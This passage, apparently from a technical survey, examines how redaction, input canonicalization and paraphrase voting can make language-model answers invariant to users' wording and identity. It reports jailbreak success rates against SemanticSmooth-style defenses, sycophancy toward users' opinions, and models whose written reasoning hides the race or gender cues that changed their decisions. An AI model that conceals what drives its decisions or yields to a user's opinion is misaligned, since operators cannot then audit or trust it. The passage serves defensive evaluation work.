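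The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralized patterns in the models' internal activations that track race, which they had identified using unrelated texts. This suggests that race explains at least part of the gap, though a college can signal other things too. In tests where names revealed race and gender, the models' written reasoning never mentioned either, even when the decision changed, so an operator can't rely on that reasoning to find this kind of leakage.

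The direction is opposite to that for dialect, so a designer can't predict whom a cue will favor just from knowing that it reveals race.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models résumés without names that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which the researchers had chosen to fit gender and ethnic stereotypes in Singapore. These are Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores for guessing the candidate's gender as the résumé revealed more:

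| Details in the résumé | F1 for gender |
| --- | --- |
| None of the four | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. When the models compared each résumé with a version that omitted the four details, the best- and worst-placed of eight groups differed in win rate by about 7 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay candidates last.

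Ordinary descriptive words can have a similar effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of résumés separately from the name and pronouns. Descriptions typical of men, such as "technical lead", led to higher salary estimates than descriptions typical of women, such as "people manager", in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained only a third to three-fifths of the gap between male and female versions, so deleting them would have left the rest. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the job described rather than gender, since the two phrases don't mean the same thing.

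### From leakage to a limit on unequal treatment

If we know how well the best possible predictor can guess from the redacted text which of two groups a user belongs to, we can put an upper bound on how differently any base model treats those groups. Suppose half of the users are landlords and half are tenants, and the system answers "the tenant must pay" to a share r_L of the landlords and a share r_T of the tenants.

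Someone who sees only the answer can use it to guess the role, by guessing "landlord" if the answer blames the tenant and "tenant" otherwise. This guess is right with probability

½ r_L + ½ (1 − r_T) = ½ + ½ (r_L − r_T)

The system produced the answer from the redacted text alone, so this guess can't be more accurate than the best possible guess from that text. If the best possible accuracy is *a*, then

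r_L − r_T ≤ 2a − 1

Reversing the guess gives the same limit for a gap in the other direction. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses this argument to limit the gap for any classifier. This limit is equivalent to the earlier one for a random first step, where 2a − 1 is the total variation distance between the two groups' redacted texts.

If the predictor is right 55% of the time (a = 0.55), the limit is 10 percentage points. A system that blames the tenant in 30% of answers to tenants can then do so in at most 40% of answers to landlords. If the predictor is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80), the limit is 60 points, so the figure for landlords could be as high as 90%.

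This is only an upper limit on the gap. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, an accuracy of about 98% in inferring gender would allow a gap of 96 points, far more than the gaps they measured.

Even a low limit protects users only on average. An accuracy of 0.55 in guessing the role could mean that one message in ten reveals it completely and the other nine reveal nothing, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The role could then determine the base model's answer to each of those revealing messages. Landlords and tenants may also write about different kinds of faults, in which case part of the gap between their answers is justified.

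The two groups must have equal weight in the calculation. If 90% of users are tenants, a predictor that always guesses "tenant" is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Putting 0.90 into the formula would give a limit of 80 points, even if the text reveals nothing and the true limit is zero.

### Why a failed prediction proves little

The limit holds only for the best possible predictor, and a real one can fall far short of it. On the original Reddit profiles in *Beyond Memorization*, Llama 2 7B inferred 51% of the attributes, Llama 2 70B 66% and GPT-4 85.5%. A tester who used only Llama 2 7B would have badly underestimated how much the text reveals.

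Deleting the words that one predictor uses has a similar weakness. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaced all names and pronouns with female ones, and models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Removing the most telling words lowered accuracy only to 60%. If the two groups had equal weight, 60% accuracy would put the limit at 20 points or more, and a better predictor might raise it much further.

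A predictor can do worse than chance on text that reveals a great deal. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) replaced the words that revealed the patient's sex in short medical case descriptions with their opposites, such as "he" with "she". A model guessing the sex gave the true answer an average probability of only 0.252, so the swap looked more private than deleting the words, according to the paper's leakage score. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average rose to 0.769 on the same text. For a two-valued attribute, a predictor that is wrong 75% of the time is as informative as one that is right 75% of the time, because anyone can reverse its guesses.

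Swapping roles in the boiler messages would therefore not make the service invariant, because a base model that favors landlords would then favor the tenants who look like landlords after the swap.

A rewriter can learn this kind of disguise by itself. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model only for making the attacker guess wrong, it learned to reword clues instead of removing them. GLM-5, a stronger attacker, then inferred 43.0% of the attributes in the harder texts. It inferred 37.7% when the rewriter was trained with the usual reward, which penalizes any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong. The base model in a real system may also be stronger than the model used to test the redaction, and an operator may later replace it with an even stronger one.

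Comparisons between redaction methods are somewhat more reliable than absolute estimates of how much can be inferred. When Duong and colleagues switched to a different family of guessing models, 124 of 504 comparisons changed, but only five reversed. In the other 119, a difference gained or lost statistical significance.

With a fixed form, an engineer can estimate the accuracy of the best possible predictor without training one, by counting how often each role submits each combination of entries. For each combination, that predictor guesses the role that submits it more often. Four fields with three options each have only 81 combinations.

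## Experiments that convert inputs to a standard form

A form with only 81 possible combinations makes leakage easy to measure, but most users write in their own words, so the system has to convert those words into the form. Researchers first built such converters for single words and later for whole requests.

### Typos and synonyms

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained BERT, an older language model, to tell positive from negative reviews. In front of it they placed a word recognizer, a small neural network trained on randomly misspelled words. The recognizer guesses each intended word, and BERT reads only the guesses. Changing one well-chosen character cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and adding the recognizer raised it to 75%.

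A more accurate word recognizer did not always make the classifier more robust, because robustness also depended on how many different outputs an attacker could get from the recognizer by varying the typo. Pruthi and colleagues call this the recognizer's sensitivity. Suppose one recognizer outputs "broiler" for every misspelling of "boiler", while another corrects most of them but outputs "bowler", "bailer" or "boxer" for the rest. The first is always wrong, but the classifier receives the same text every time, whereas the second gives an attacker three wrong words to choose from.

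*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) applies the idea to synonyms. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), the method represents words as lists of numbers, groups words whose numbers are close together, and gives each group a single code. If "boiler" and "heater" share a code, swapping them does not change the classifier's input. Forming the groups is difficult because the numbers mostly reflect the contexts in which a word appears, so "landlord" and "tenant" can be close together unless the designer corrects for this. If they shared a code, the boiler service could not distinguish damage caused by the landlord from damage caused by the tenant.

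### Robust encodings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, worked out how to choose the groups for typos. Their system computes f(x) = g(α(x)), where the encoding function α replaces each word separately and g produces the answer from the result. They sorted the 100,000 most common English words into clusters, and α replaces each word with the most common member of its cluster. It treats a misspelling as the most common word it could have come from, and replaces a string that resembles no known word with a blank.

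The attacker can make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighboring ones, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even the sentence "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million versions under these rules.

A good set of clusters C needs stability, meaning that a word and its typos get the same code, and fidelity, meaning that different words keep different codes:

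Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the position for w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over w's cluster. Giving all words the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, while giving each word its own code would maximize fidelity but let an attacker turn many words into others.

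Jones and colleagues compare two ways of forming clusters. The connected-component method maximizes stability. It links any two words that share a typo and puts all words that are connected, directly or through other words, into one cluster. "At" and "about" share no typo, because one edit can lengthen "at" to three letters at most and shorten "about" to four at least. But "abet" connects them:

> at → aet ← abet → abot ← about

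"At" and "about" therefore get the same code, through the same kind of chain that connects small rewordings of the boiler question.

The agglomerative method starts with every word in its own cluster and keeps merging clusters as long as this increases γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, where γ = 0.3. Merging two words with frequencies *a* and *b* lowers fidelity by 2ab/(a + b), which is never more than twice the frequency of the rarer word. Suppose "at" makes up 0.5% of all words, "about" 0.2% and "abet" 0.0001%. Merging "at" with "about" lowers fidelity by about 0.0029. If they stay separate, typos of "abet" can map to two codes instead of one, but this lowers stability by only 0.000001, so the method doesn't merge them.

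Testers usually measure robustness by searching for harmful typos, but the search can miss some. Jones and colleagues can calculate robustness exactly because the classifier sees only the encoded sentence. They list the codes each word can receive and form every combination. If three words can each receive two codes and the others only one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 encoded sentences, even if millions of misspelled versions map to them. Jones and colleagues run the classifier on all eight and count the sentence as correct only if every answer is right. They count the few sentences (0.009%) with more than 10,000 encodings as failures.

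These are averages over six tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions are duplicates:

| System | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under a simple search for harmful typos | Accuracy against all allowed typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | At most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on extra text with typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | At most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | At most 35.3% |
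| Connected components and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agglomerative clusters and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The typo corrector is the word recognizer from Pruthi and colleagues. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the allowed typos, so the corrector's accuracy against all of them is probably well below 35.3%. Agglomerative clusters do better than connected components both with and without typos, but they still score 10.1 points lower than plain BERT on clean text. The loss ranged from 3.9 points for recognizing paraphrases in news to 15.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that probably depends more on exact wording.

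The 71.3% figure holds for one trained classifier and does not measure invariance by construction. Only 45.9% of test sentences had a single encoding with agglomerative clusters, compared with 61.9% with connected components. For those sentences, any base model would receive the same text from every misspelled version. For the others, the calculation would have to be repeated if the classifier were replaced. Jones and colleagues also trained BERT on encoded text. A chatbot without such training would have to interpret sentences in which common words have replaced rarer ones.

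The method works much better against scrambled letters. If an attacker can only reorder a word's inner letters, the code can be the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order, and the last letter. "Boiler" and "bolier" then have the same code. Accuracy was 81.4% with or without scrambling, while plain BERT's fell from 86.2% to 15.7%. The clusters can't grow through chains, because a scramble of a scramble is still a scramble of the original word. Some distinct words, such as "form" and "from", also end up with the same code.

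### Sentences from a fixed grammar

A table of single words can't recognize that "packed up" means "broken". Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates ordinary language into commands or database queries, handle whole sentences instead. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) has a language model restate each request as a canonical sentence, meaning one that a fixed grammar allows. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021), describes the procedure in more detail:

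1. The system finds 20 example requests similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with their canonical sentences.
2. The language model writes a canonical sentence for the new request, one word piece at a time.
3. At each step, a program blocks every word piece that can't lead to a sentence allowed by the grammar.
4. Ordinary code converts the finished sentence into a command.

For the boiler service, the grammar might allow only sentences such as "Who pays for a broken boiler in a rented home, cause unknown?" Blocking all other outputs guarantees that the output follows the grammar, but it can still be wrong, because the grammar allows "cause tenant" as well as "cause unknown".

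Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, call a well-formed but incorrect output a silent error, because nothing later in the system can detect it. They trained two small models to convert pizza orders into a fixed format and tested them on 1,357 orders written by people. The formats carried the same information but looked different. For an order with extra cheese and pepperoni, one format used plain words ("pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni"), another used symbols ("p 1 +cheese pepperoni"), and the dataset's own format used nested brackets. These are the results for the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B:

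| Format | Correct | Silent errors | Unreadable output | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Nested brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |

The model was about equally accurate with plain words and brackets, but it made fewer than half as many silent errors with plain words. Much of the difference came from negation, since the plain format keeps "no onions" as the customer said it. The model silently got a negation wrong in 2.0% of orders with brackets and 0.2% with plain words.

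Ahmed and colleagues also trained the models to refuse anything that isn't purely an order. Qwen refused 96% to 99% of such inputs, depending on the format, but the two models refused 2.1% to 10.1% of real orders. With the plain format, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders containing a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the rest. Politeness should make no difference, so the refusal rule may itself break invariance.

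### How often paraphrases reach the same form

Even if the converter is imperfect, having only 81 possible forms means the boiler service could generate an answer to each one in advance, have a lawyer check them all, and store them. Two users whose messages produced the same form would then get the same stored answer. *QO-Bench* (2026) describes one of its systems as "invariant by design" because it builds database queries from a typed specification, like the entries in a drop-down form, and ignores how the question is worded. When users write free text, an operator still has to measure how often equivalent messages lead to the same form.

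Models differ widely in how often they translate two wordings of a question into the same query. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 200 database questions and had models translate every version into SQL, the standard language for database queries. They generated ten queries for each wording, removed superficial differences such as spacing and the order of conditions, and took the most common query. Two wordings of the same question led to the same query 32.8% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 89.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the differences are harmless. For example, counting rows and counting ID numbers give the same total unless some ID numbers are missing.

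Having a model fill in a form doesn't necessarily make its output more uniform. In a separate test without paraphrases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini fill in fields for the tables, conditions and grouping, and ordinary code then assembled the query. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.5%, but the average number of different queries per question also rose, from 1.9 to 2.5. The fields probably left the model too much freedom, since they accept whole expressions rather than only entries from a short list.

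*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found the same sensitivity when models translate text into formal mathematics. Closely matching paraphrases could change whether the translation was valid and faithful to the original.

In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) tested a standard form with few options. The system reduces each request to an action and a target, such as "retrieve email", and uses them as a key for storing and reusing a plan. On voice-assistant commands with eight possible keys, a classifier with 22 million parameters chose the right key 91.1% of the time. GPT-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, did so 68.8% of the time, though it was given no examples and the classifier had eight per key. If mistakes are independent, two equivalent commands would both get the right key 83% of the time with the classifier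 and 47% with the language model. A few more pairs would match because both commands got the same wrong key. On a harder set with 20 keys, the classifier was right 55.3% of the time, so by the same calculation both commands would get the right key in 31% of pairs.

As with robust encodings, merging more inputs can make a converter look better than it is. In one comparison, leaving the action out of the key raised the classifier's accuracy on the easier commands from 90.1% to 92.7%, but it also gave "check email" and "send email" the same key.

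The system can also decline to choose a key when the classifier's confidence is low. In one run on the easier commands, declining 12% of requests raised accuracy on the rest from 92.4% to 95.4%. On the harder set, Basu could eliminate all errors only by declining 271 of 280 requests.

*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a language model to convert questions for business databases into a standard description of what the user wants, so that the system can reuse stored answers. The system found a stored answer for 82% of requests on average, compared with 28.2% when matching the exact text and 55.6% when matching the structure of SQL queries. Part of the gain comes from questions in ordinary language, about a third of the requests, which the structural method can't process. A match also doesn't show that the two requests should have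 received the same description.

Converting questions to a fixed template can leave most of a model's sensitivity to paraphrasing in place. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays. They converted every question to "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" With this template, the rate at which paraphrasing flipped the answer fell from 15.6% to 12.4%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%.

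The remaining flips come from a flaw in the conversion. The model ran with its randomness switched off, so identical questions about the same image should get identical answers. When an answer flipped, the converter must have filled the template with different text. It might have written "pneumothorax" in one version and "collapsed lung" in another, which mean the same thing. A fixed list with one name for each finding would prevent this, provided that the converter always chose the right entry.

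### Free rewriting by a language model

When a language model rewrites messages freely, an operator can only measure whether the answers improve, and the improvements so far are modest.

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a short instruction to give variables clear standard names raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 48% to 58% on 100 problems with altered variable names. With so few problems, the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077). An instruction that also asked for a written summary of the changes raised accuracy only to 53%. In both cases, the model still saw the altered names.

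Recent models often clean up their input without being asked. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that Qwen3-30B rewrote almost every math problem with typos or shuffled letters before solving it, unless the typos were too heavy for it to reconstruct the words. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrases written by language models do less harm than other changes to a prompt and sometimes improve the answers. It suggests that the paraphrases may make the language more standard.

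Rewriting dialect has had mixed results. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) had GPT-5-mini translate 647 search queries from African American English into mainstream English, then ran the translations through six search systems. Three systems found the right document more reliably, and the other three did not change. Translation did not close the gap between the dialects in any system where that gap was significant.

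Converting inputs to a standard form can make results worse even when the conversion is correct. *ViDia2Std* (2026) converted Vietnamese dialects to standard Vietnamese before translating them into English. Errors in the conversion caused only 17.5% of the cases where this made the translation worse. Sometimes the translation system did worse on a correct standard sentence than on the original dialect.

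Free rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this in tasks such as paraphrasing radiology findings. If a landlord writes "The tenant may have overloaded the boiler" and the rewriter outputs "The tenant overloaded the boiler", the new version presents a suspicion as fact, which could change the verdict. A form could prevent this by having separate entries for suspected and confirmed causes, though the converter would still have to choose the right one.

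## Experiments that vote across rephrasings

A single rewrite can introduce an error, for example by presenting a suspicion as a fact. Paraphrase voting collects answers to several rewrites, in the hope that the good answers outnumber the bad ones. This works only if the rewrites contain different errors. A better-known method asks the same prompt several times, but it deals with a different kind of error, so its successes don't necessarily carry over to paraphrase voting.

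### Many samples of one prompt

Self-consistency randomly samples several chains of reasoning from a model for the same question and returns the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's 2022 model PaLM 540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. The right answer can win with a share of only 30% if the wrong ones are scattered over many values, as they often are in math. With only two possible answers, it needs more than half:

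| Chance that one answer is right | Vote over 5 samples is right | Vote over 25 samples is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Accuracy rises steadily only on questions where the most likely answer is right, though the guide lists this rise as a property of the method. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 samples with single answers and found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each word predicted which problems would benefit from a vote.

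Self-consistency draws every sample from the same wording of a question, so it can't cancel an effect of that wording. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) therefore splits a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases of a math problem. For example, forty samples might be split into five for each of eight wordings. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of new wordings from the effect of extra samples.

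### Random error and shared bias

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a formula for the difference between the two methods. They write the answer to wording k as the correct answer, plus a bias bₖ that the wording always causes, plus a random error that averages out to zero. If the random errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of K answers has this expected squared error:

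(average of b₁, …, b_K)² + σ²/K

Collecting more answers shrinks the second term but not necessarily the first. In self-consistency, all the biases are the same, so the first term stays at b₁² however many samples the system takes. Paraphrase voting replaces b₁ with the average bias of several wordings, which can be smaller or larger.

Suppose the landlord asks what the boiler repair should cost, and the right answer is £300. Each wording shifts the model's estimate by a fixed amount, and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of £40:

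| What the service averages | Shift caused by each wording | Expected squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer to wording A | +£20 | 20² + 40² = 2,000 | £45 |
| Four answers to wording A | +£20 | 20² + 40²/4 = 800 | £28 |
| One answer to each of four wordings | +£20, −£30, +£50, −£20 | 5² + 40²/4 = 425 | £21 |
| One answer to each of four wordings | +£20, +£60, +£50, +£70 | 50² + 40²/4 = 2,900 | £54 |

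In the third row, the shifts nearly cancel. In the last row, they are all in the same direction, and averaging four wordings does worse than asking wording A once. The formula can't predict which case will occur, so someone has to measure the shifts.

### When one wording works better than the rest

Li and colleagues measured it in models that control robots. These models receive a camera image and an instruction and output movements. The main one, OpenVLA, is a version of Llama 2 7B retrained for this purpose. For each simulated task, it had learned from exactly one wording of the instruction.

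Averaging movements can be dangerous, since the average of two grasps from opposite sides is a collision. The system instead executed the medoid, which is the proposed movement closest to all the others. Each result comes from 250 attempts at ten tasks:

| Instructions given to OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| Four samples of the training instruction, medoid | 86.4% |
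| Training instruction and three paraphrases, medoid | 68.8% |
| Four samples of one paraphrase, medoid | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases, most confident answer | 57.6% |
| Three paraphrases, medoid | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |

Replacing the training instruction with a single paraphrase lowered the score by 38.0 percentage points. Voting over three paraphrases still scored 32.4 points below the training instruction, and its gain over a single paraphrase could be due to chance. Sampling one paraphrase four times did at least as well as voting over three different ones. This suggests that voting removed some random error but not a bias the paraphrases shared. Paraphrases that changed the sentence structure lowered the score most, by 48.0 points, compared with 14.8 for those that replaced individual words.

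One of the researchers read all 240 paraphrases in the evaluation and judged that 78 changed the task, although a language model had accepted every one. These faulty paraphrases don't explain the losses, which stayed about the same when Li and colleagues counted only the paraphrases that passed the human check.

Training on paraphrases did solve the problem. After about an hour of further training on 210 phrasings, OpenVLA completed 83.6% of the tasks with a paraphrase and 81.6% with the original instruction. It also reached 83.6% on phrasings held out of training. A copy given the same amount of training on only the original instructions still fell to 50.8% with a paraphrase. The retrained model still relied on its instructions, because it completed only 2.8% of the tasks when given the instruction for a different one. Voting after this training brought no measurable benefit, and four instructions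 took 2.98 times as long to process as one.

These losses would probably be smaller in chat models, which have seen most common questions in many wordings. Even among robot models, two stronger ones lost only 10.4 and 7.2 points when the instruction was paraphrased, on tasks where only the instruction revealed the goal. Paraphrasing also changed average accuracy only slightly in Faghih and colleagues' tests of chat models.

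For a chat model, the user's wording may even be one of the worse phrasings. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) tested voting across a model's answers to several interpretations of a question. On one set of yes/no questions, GPT-3.5 scored 54.9% with the original question, between 60.1% and 75.2% with each of three interpretations, and 72.6% with the vote. The vote beat two of the interpretations but not the best one, which a designer may not be able to identify in advance. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that combining two prompts helped mainly on questions where both did moderately well, rather than where one did much better than the other.

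The formula itself applies to any model. What has to be measured for each application is whether the biases of its paraphrases cancel.

### Agreement and correctness

Voting can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. Liu (2026) studied this in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* for social scientists who use language models to label texts. Two researchers with the same categories in mind may word their instructions differently and get different labels.

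Liu wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort 500 questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time when told to "examine the meaning of the question" and 54.6% when asked what kind of answer someone would be expecting. On average, two versions produced different labels 29% of the time. Among human coders, disagreement above about 20% usually counts as a problem.

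When the label came from a vote over several versions, two votes agreed nearly 90% of the time with five versions each and about 95% with ten. Any two batches of ten drawn at random from the same 20 versions share five on average, so votes over entirely new wordings might agree less. Liu also reports an increase of about 9% in accuracy. (Other accuracy figures in the paper's introduction don't match its results table, so this one may be unreliable too.)

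But voting would raise agreement just as much if the most common answer were wrong. Suppose four out of five wordings of the boiler question produce the same verdict. Two users with randomly chosen wordings then get matching verdicts 68% of the time, while two majority votes, each over five randomly chosen wordings, match 89% of the time. If the common verdict is "the tenant" and the correct one is "the landlord", voting also raises the chance of a wrong answer from 80% to 94%.

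Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and sees signs of it in a second task, grading the truth of public statements on a six-point scale. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the correct grade ranged only from 75.5% to 77.0% across 20 instructions, but the models chose the exact grade only about 30% of the time. The term fits only loosely, because individual grades again changed often while the average stayed similar. Two instructions led to the same grade for just 46% to 71% of the statements. Liu tested voting only on the question-sorting task, with two small models from 2024.

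### Rewriting jailbreak prompts

SmoothLLM changes random characters in a prompt, which makes ordinary questions harder to read. SemanticSmooth, which Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tries to avoid this by having a language model rewrite the prompt. It appeared as a preprint in 2024. The system has seven kinds of rewrites:

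- correcting spelling and grammar
- changing all verbs to the past tense
- replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms
- translating the prompt into French
- summarizing it
- paraphrasing it
- formatting it with headings and lists

The base model answers several rewritten copies, and the system picks one of the answers by SmoothLLM's voting rule, applied to whether each answer is a refusal. In the full version, a small network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt. These are results for Vicuna 13B, an old open model:

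| Defense | Nonsense-string jailbreaks that succeed | Persuasive jailbreaks that succeed | Instructions followed | Physical reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 46.8% | 68.4% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 2.7% | 50.0% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 22.7% | 42.0% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 15.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 49.6% |
| Vote over summaries | 5.3% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 58.4% |
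| Vote over a random mix of rewrites | 8.7% | 46.7% | 30.7% | 56.9% |
| Vote over chosen rewrites | 4.0% | 22.0% | 44.2% | 67.4% |

Voting over paraphrases defended against persuasive jailbreaks no better than a single paraphrase, though a different model wrote the single one. The formula predicts this, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the persuasion. Summaries worked better, probably because they can drop the made-up story that persuades the model. Voting over paraphrases did improve accuracy on ordinary tasks, where more of the errors may have been random.

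In the 2024 preprint, the network that chooses the rewrites learned to pick mostly summaries and formatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and past-tense changes for ordinary requests. It was trained on two of the kinds of jailbreak used in the tests, so it may do worse on new kinds. When attackers designed persuasive jailbreaks against the defended system, 36.0% succeeded, compared with 74.7% without a defense.

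Rewrites meant to preserve meaning can alter the request. One prompt asks for a film review in English with no capital letters. The past-tense version begins "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request, and the summary drops the requirement to use English. In the boiler service, changing "The boiler is broken" to "The boiler was broken" would suggest that someone has already fixed it. A summary could leave out the leak the tenant reported a month earlier. If most rewrites lose the same fact, voting can't restore it.

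The full defense increased the average response time from 0.71 to 51.38 seconds on one graphics processor and from 0.24 to 3.41 seconds on four.

### Opinions that every rephrasing repeats

When the landlord writes "I think my tenant must pay for the broken boiler. Am I right?", a faithful paraphrase keeps the opinion:

- "Isn't my tenant responsible for the cost of the broken boiler?"
- "I believe the tenant owes me for the boiler repair. Correct?"
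- "The boiler's broken and I reckon the tenant should pay. Do you agree?"

If the base model is sycophantic, all three push it towards "the tenant". The biases may differ in size, but they point the same way, so they can't cancel.

A vote can even widen the gap between users. Suppose the base model blames the tenant in 10% of its answers when the tenant asks. When the landlord asks, the figure depends on how strongly the opinion influences the model. This is the chance that the service tells each user that the tenant must pay, if the answers are independent:

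| Who asks | One answer | Vote over 5 | Vote over 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | 10% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Landlord, moderate influence | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Landlord, strong influence | 60% | 68% | 85% |

With moderate influence, the gap between the two users shrinks from 30 to 15 points, but only after 25 answers. With strong influence, it grows from 50 to 85 points. Voting helps if the opinion isn't strong enough to change the most common answer and does harm if it is.

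Experiments that vary the wording of an opinion, such as the one by Seo and colleagues, suggest that such biases usually push answers in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that the user's claimed expertise changed how often a model agreed with wrong opinions by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. A paraphraser that only makes the landlord sound more or less expert would therefore change little.

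Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, tested voting as a defense against sycophancy, though with five samples of one prompt instead of paraphrases. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from the user added. Even with the vote, the models gave the user's wrong answer 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 38% of the time on general exam questions. Some of these answers were probably ordinary mistakes that happened to match the suggestion.

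For one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Hu and colleagues also report results without a vote. On the exam questions with a user's suggestion, voting raised accuracy from 38.1% to 42.0%. With three other kinds of misleading hint, such as an answer that seems to have leaked through the question's metadata, it raised accuracy once and lowered it twice:

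| Misleading hint | Accuracy without a vote | Accuracy with a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's suggestion | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Code that checks the answer | 46.3% | 44.5% |
| Answer in the metadata | 41.6% | 35.5% |

The boiler service could remove the opinion first and then paraphrase what remains. It could also include versions with the opposite opinion, such as "I think I must pay for my tenant's boiler." If the landlord's and the tenant's messages led to the same balanced set of versions, averaging over the set would give both users the same distribution of answers, even if the biases did not cancel exactly. But to build that set, the system must find the opinion and reduce both messages to the same underlying question, which is as hard as redaction and canonicalization.

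### Choosing one of several long answers

Long answers rarely match word for word, so a system can't choose one by counting identical answers. It can group them by meaning, or it can return the answer most similar to the rest, much as the robot system chose a movement.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared ways of finding such an answer among ten samples of one prompt. One method puts all ten answers into a new prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others. Another measures how many words the answers share. Their own method adds six trained markers to the end of each answer, uses the model's internal response to them as a numerical summary of the answer, and picks the answer whose summary is closest to the others. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

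| Method | Chosen answer belongs to the majority | Accuracy on short-answer questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer at random | 74.9% | 64.3% |
| Asking the model to choose | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| Counting shared words | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| Comparing learned summaries | 93.0% | 72.3% |
| Vote over exactly matching answers | Not applicable | 72.2% |

Asking the model to choose an answer yielded a majority answer only slightly more often than picking at random. For the three models tested, this method also added 7% to 18% to the running time, compared with less than 1% for the learned summaries. Both increases are on top of the time spent generating ten answers. The exact-match vote improved Llama 3.1 8B by 7.9 points but the stronger Llama 3.3 70B by only 1.3, from 81.4% to 82.7%.

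A central answer is still a complete reply, with a tone, reasons and advice that the vote did not cover. If the service returns the reply to the landlord's "I reckon the tenant should pay", the user may get the correct verdict, that the landlord is at fault, followed by a claim that the tenant has behaved badly. The service can limit this by extracting the verdict from each reply, voting on the verdicts, and showing only the winning one. Any explanation would then have to come from a separate run that receives the winning verdict but not the user's opinion.

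### Swapping answers for model judges

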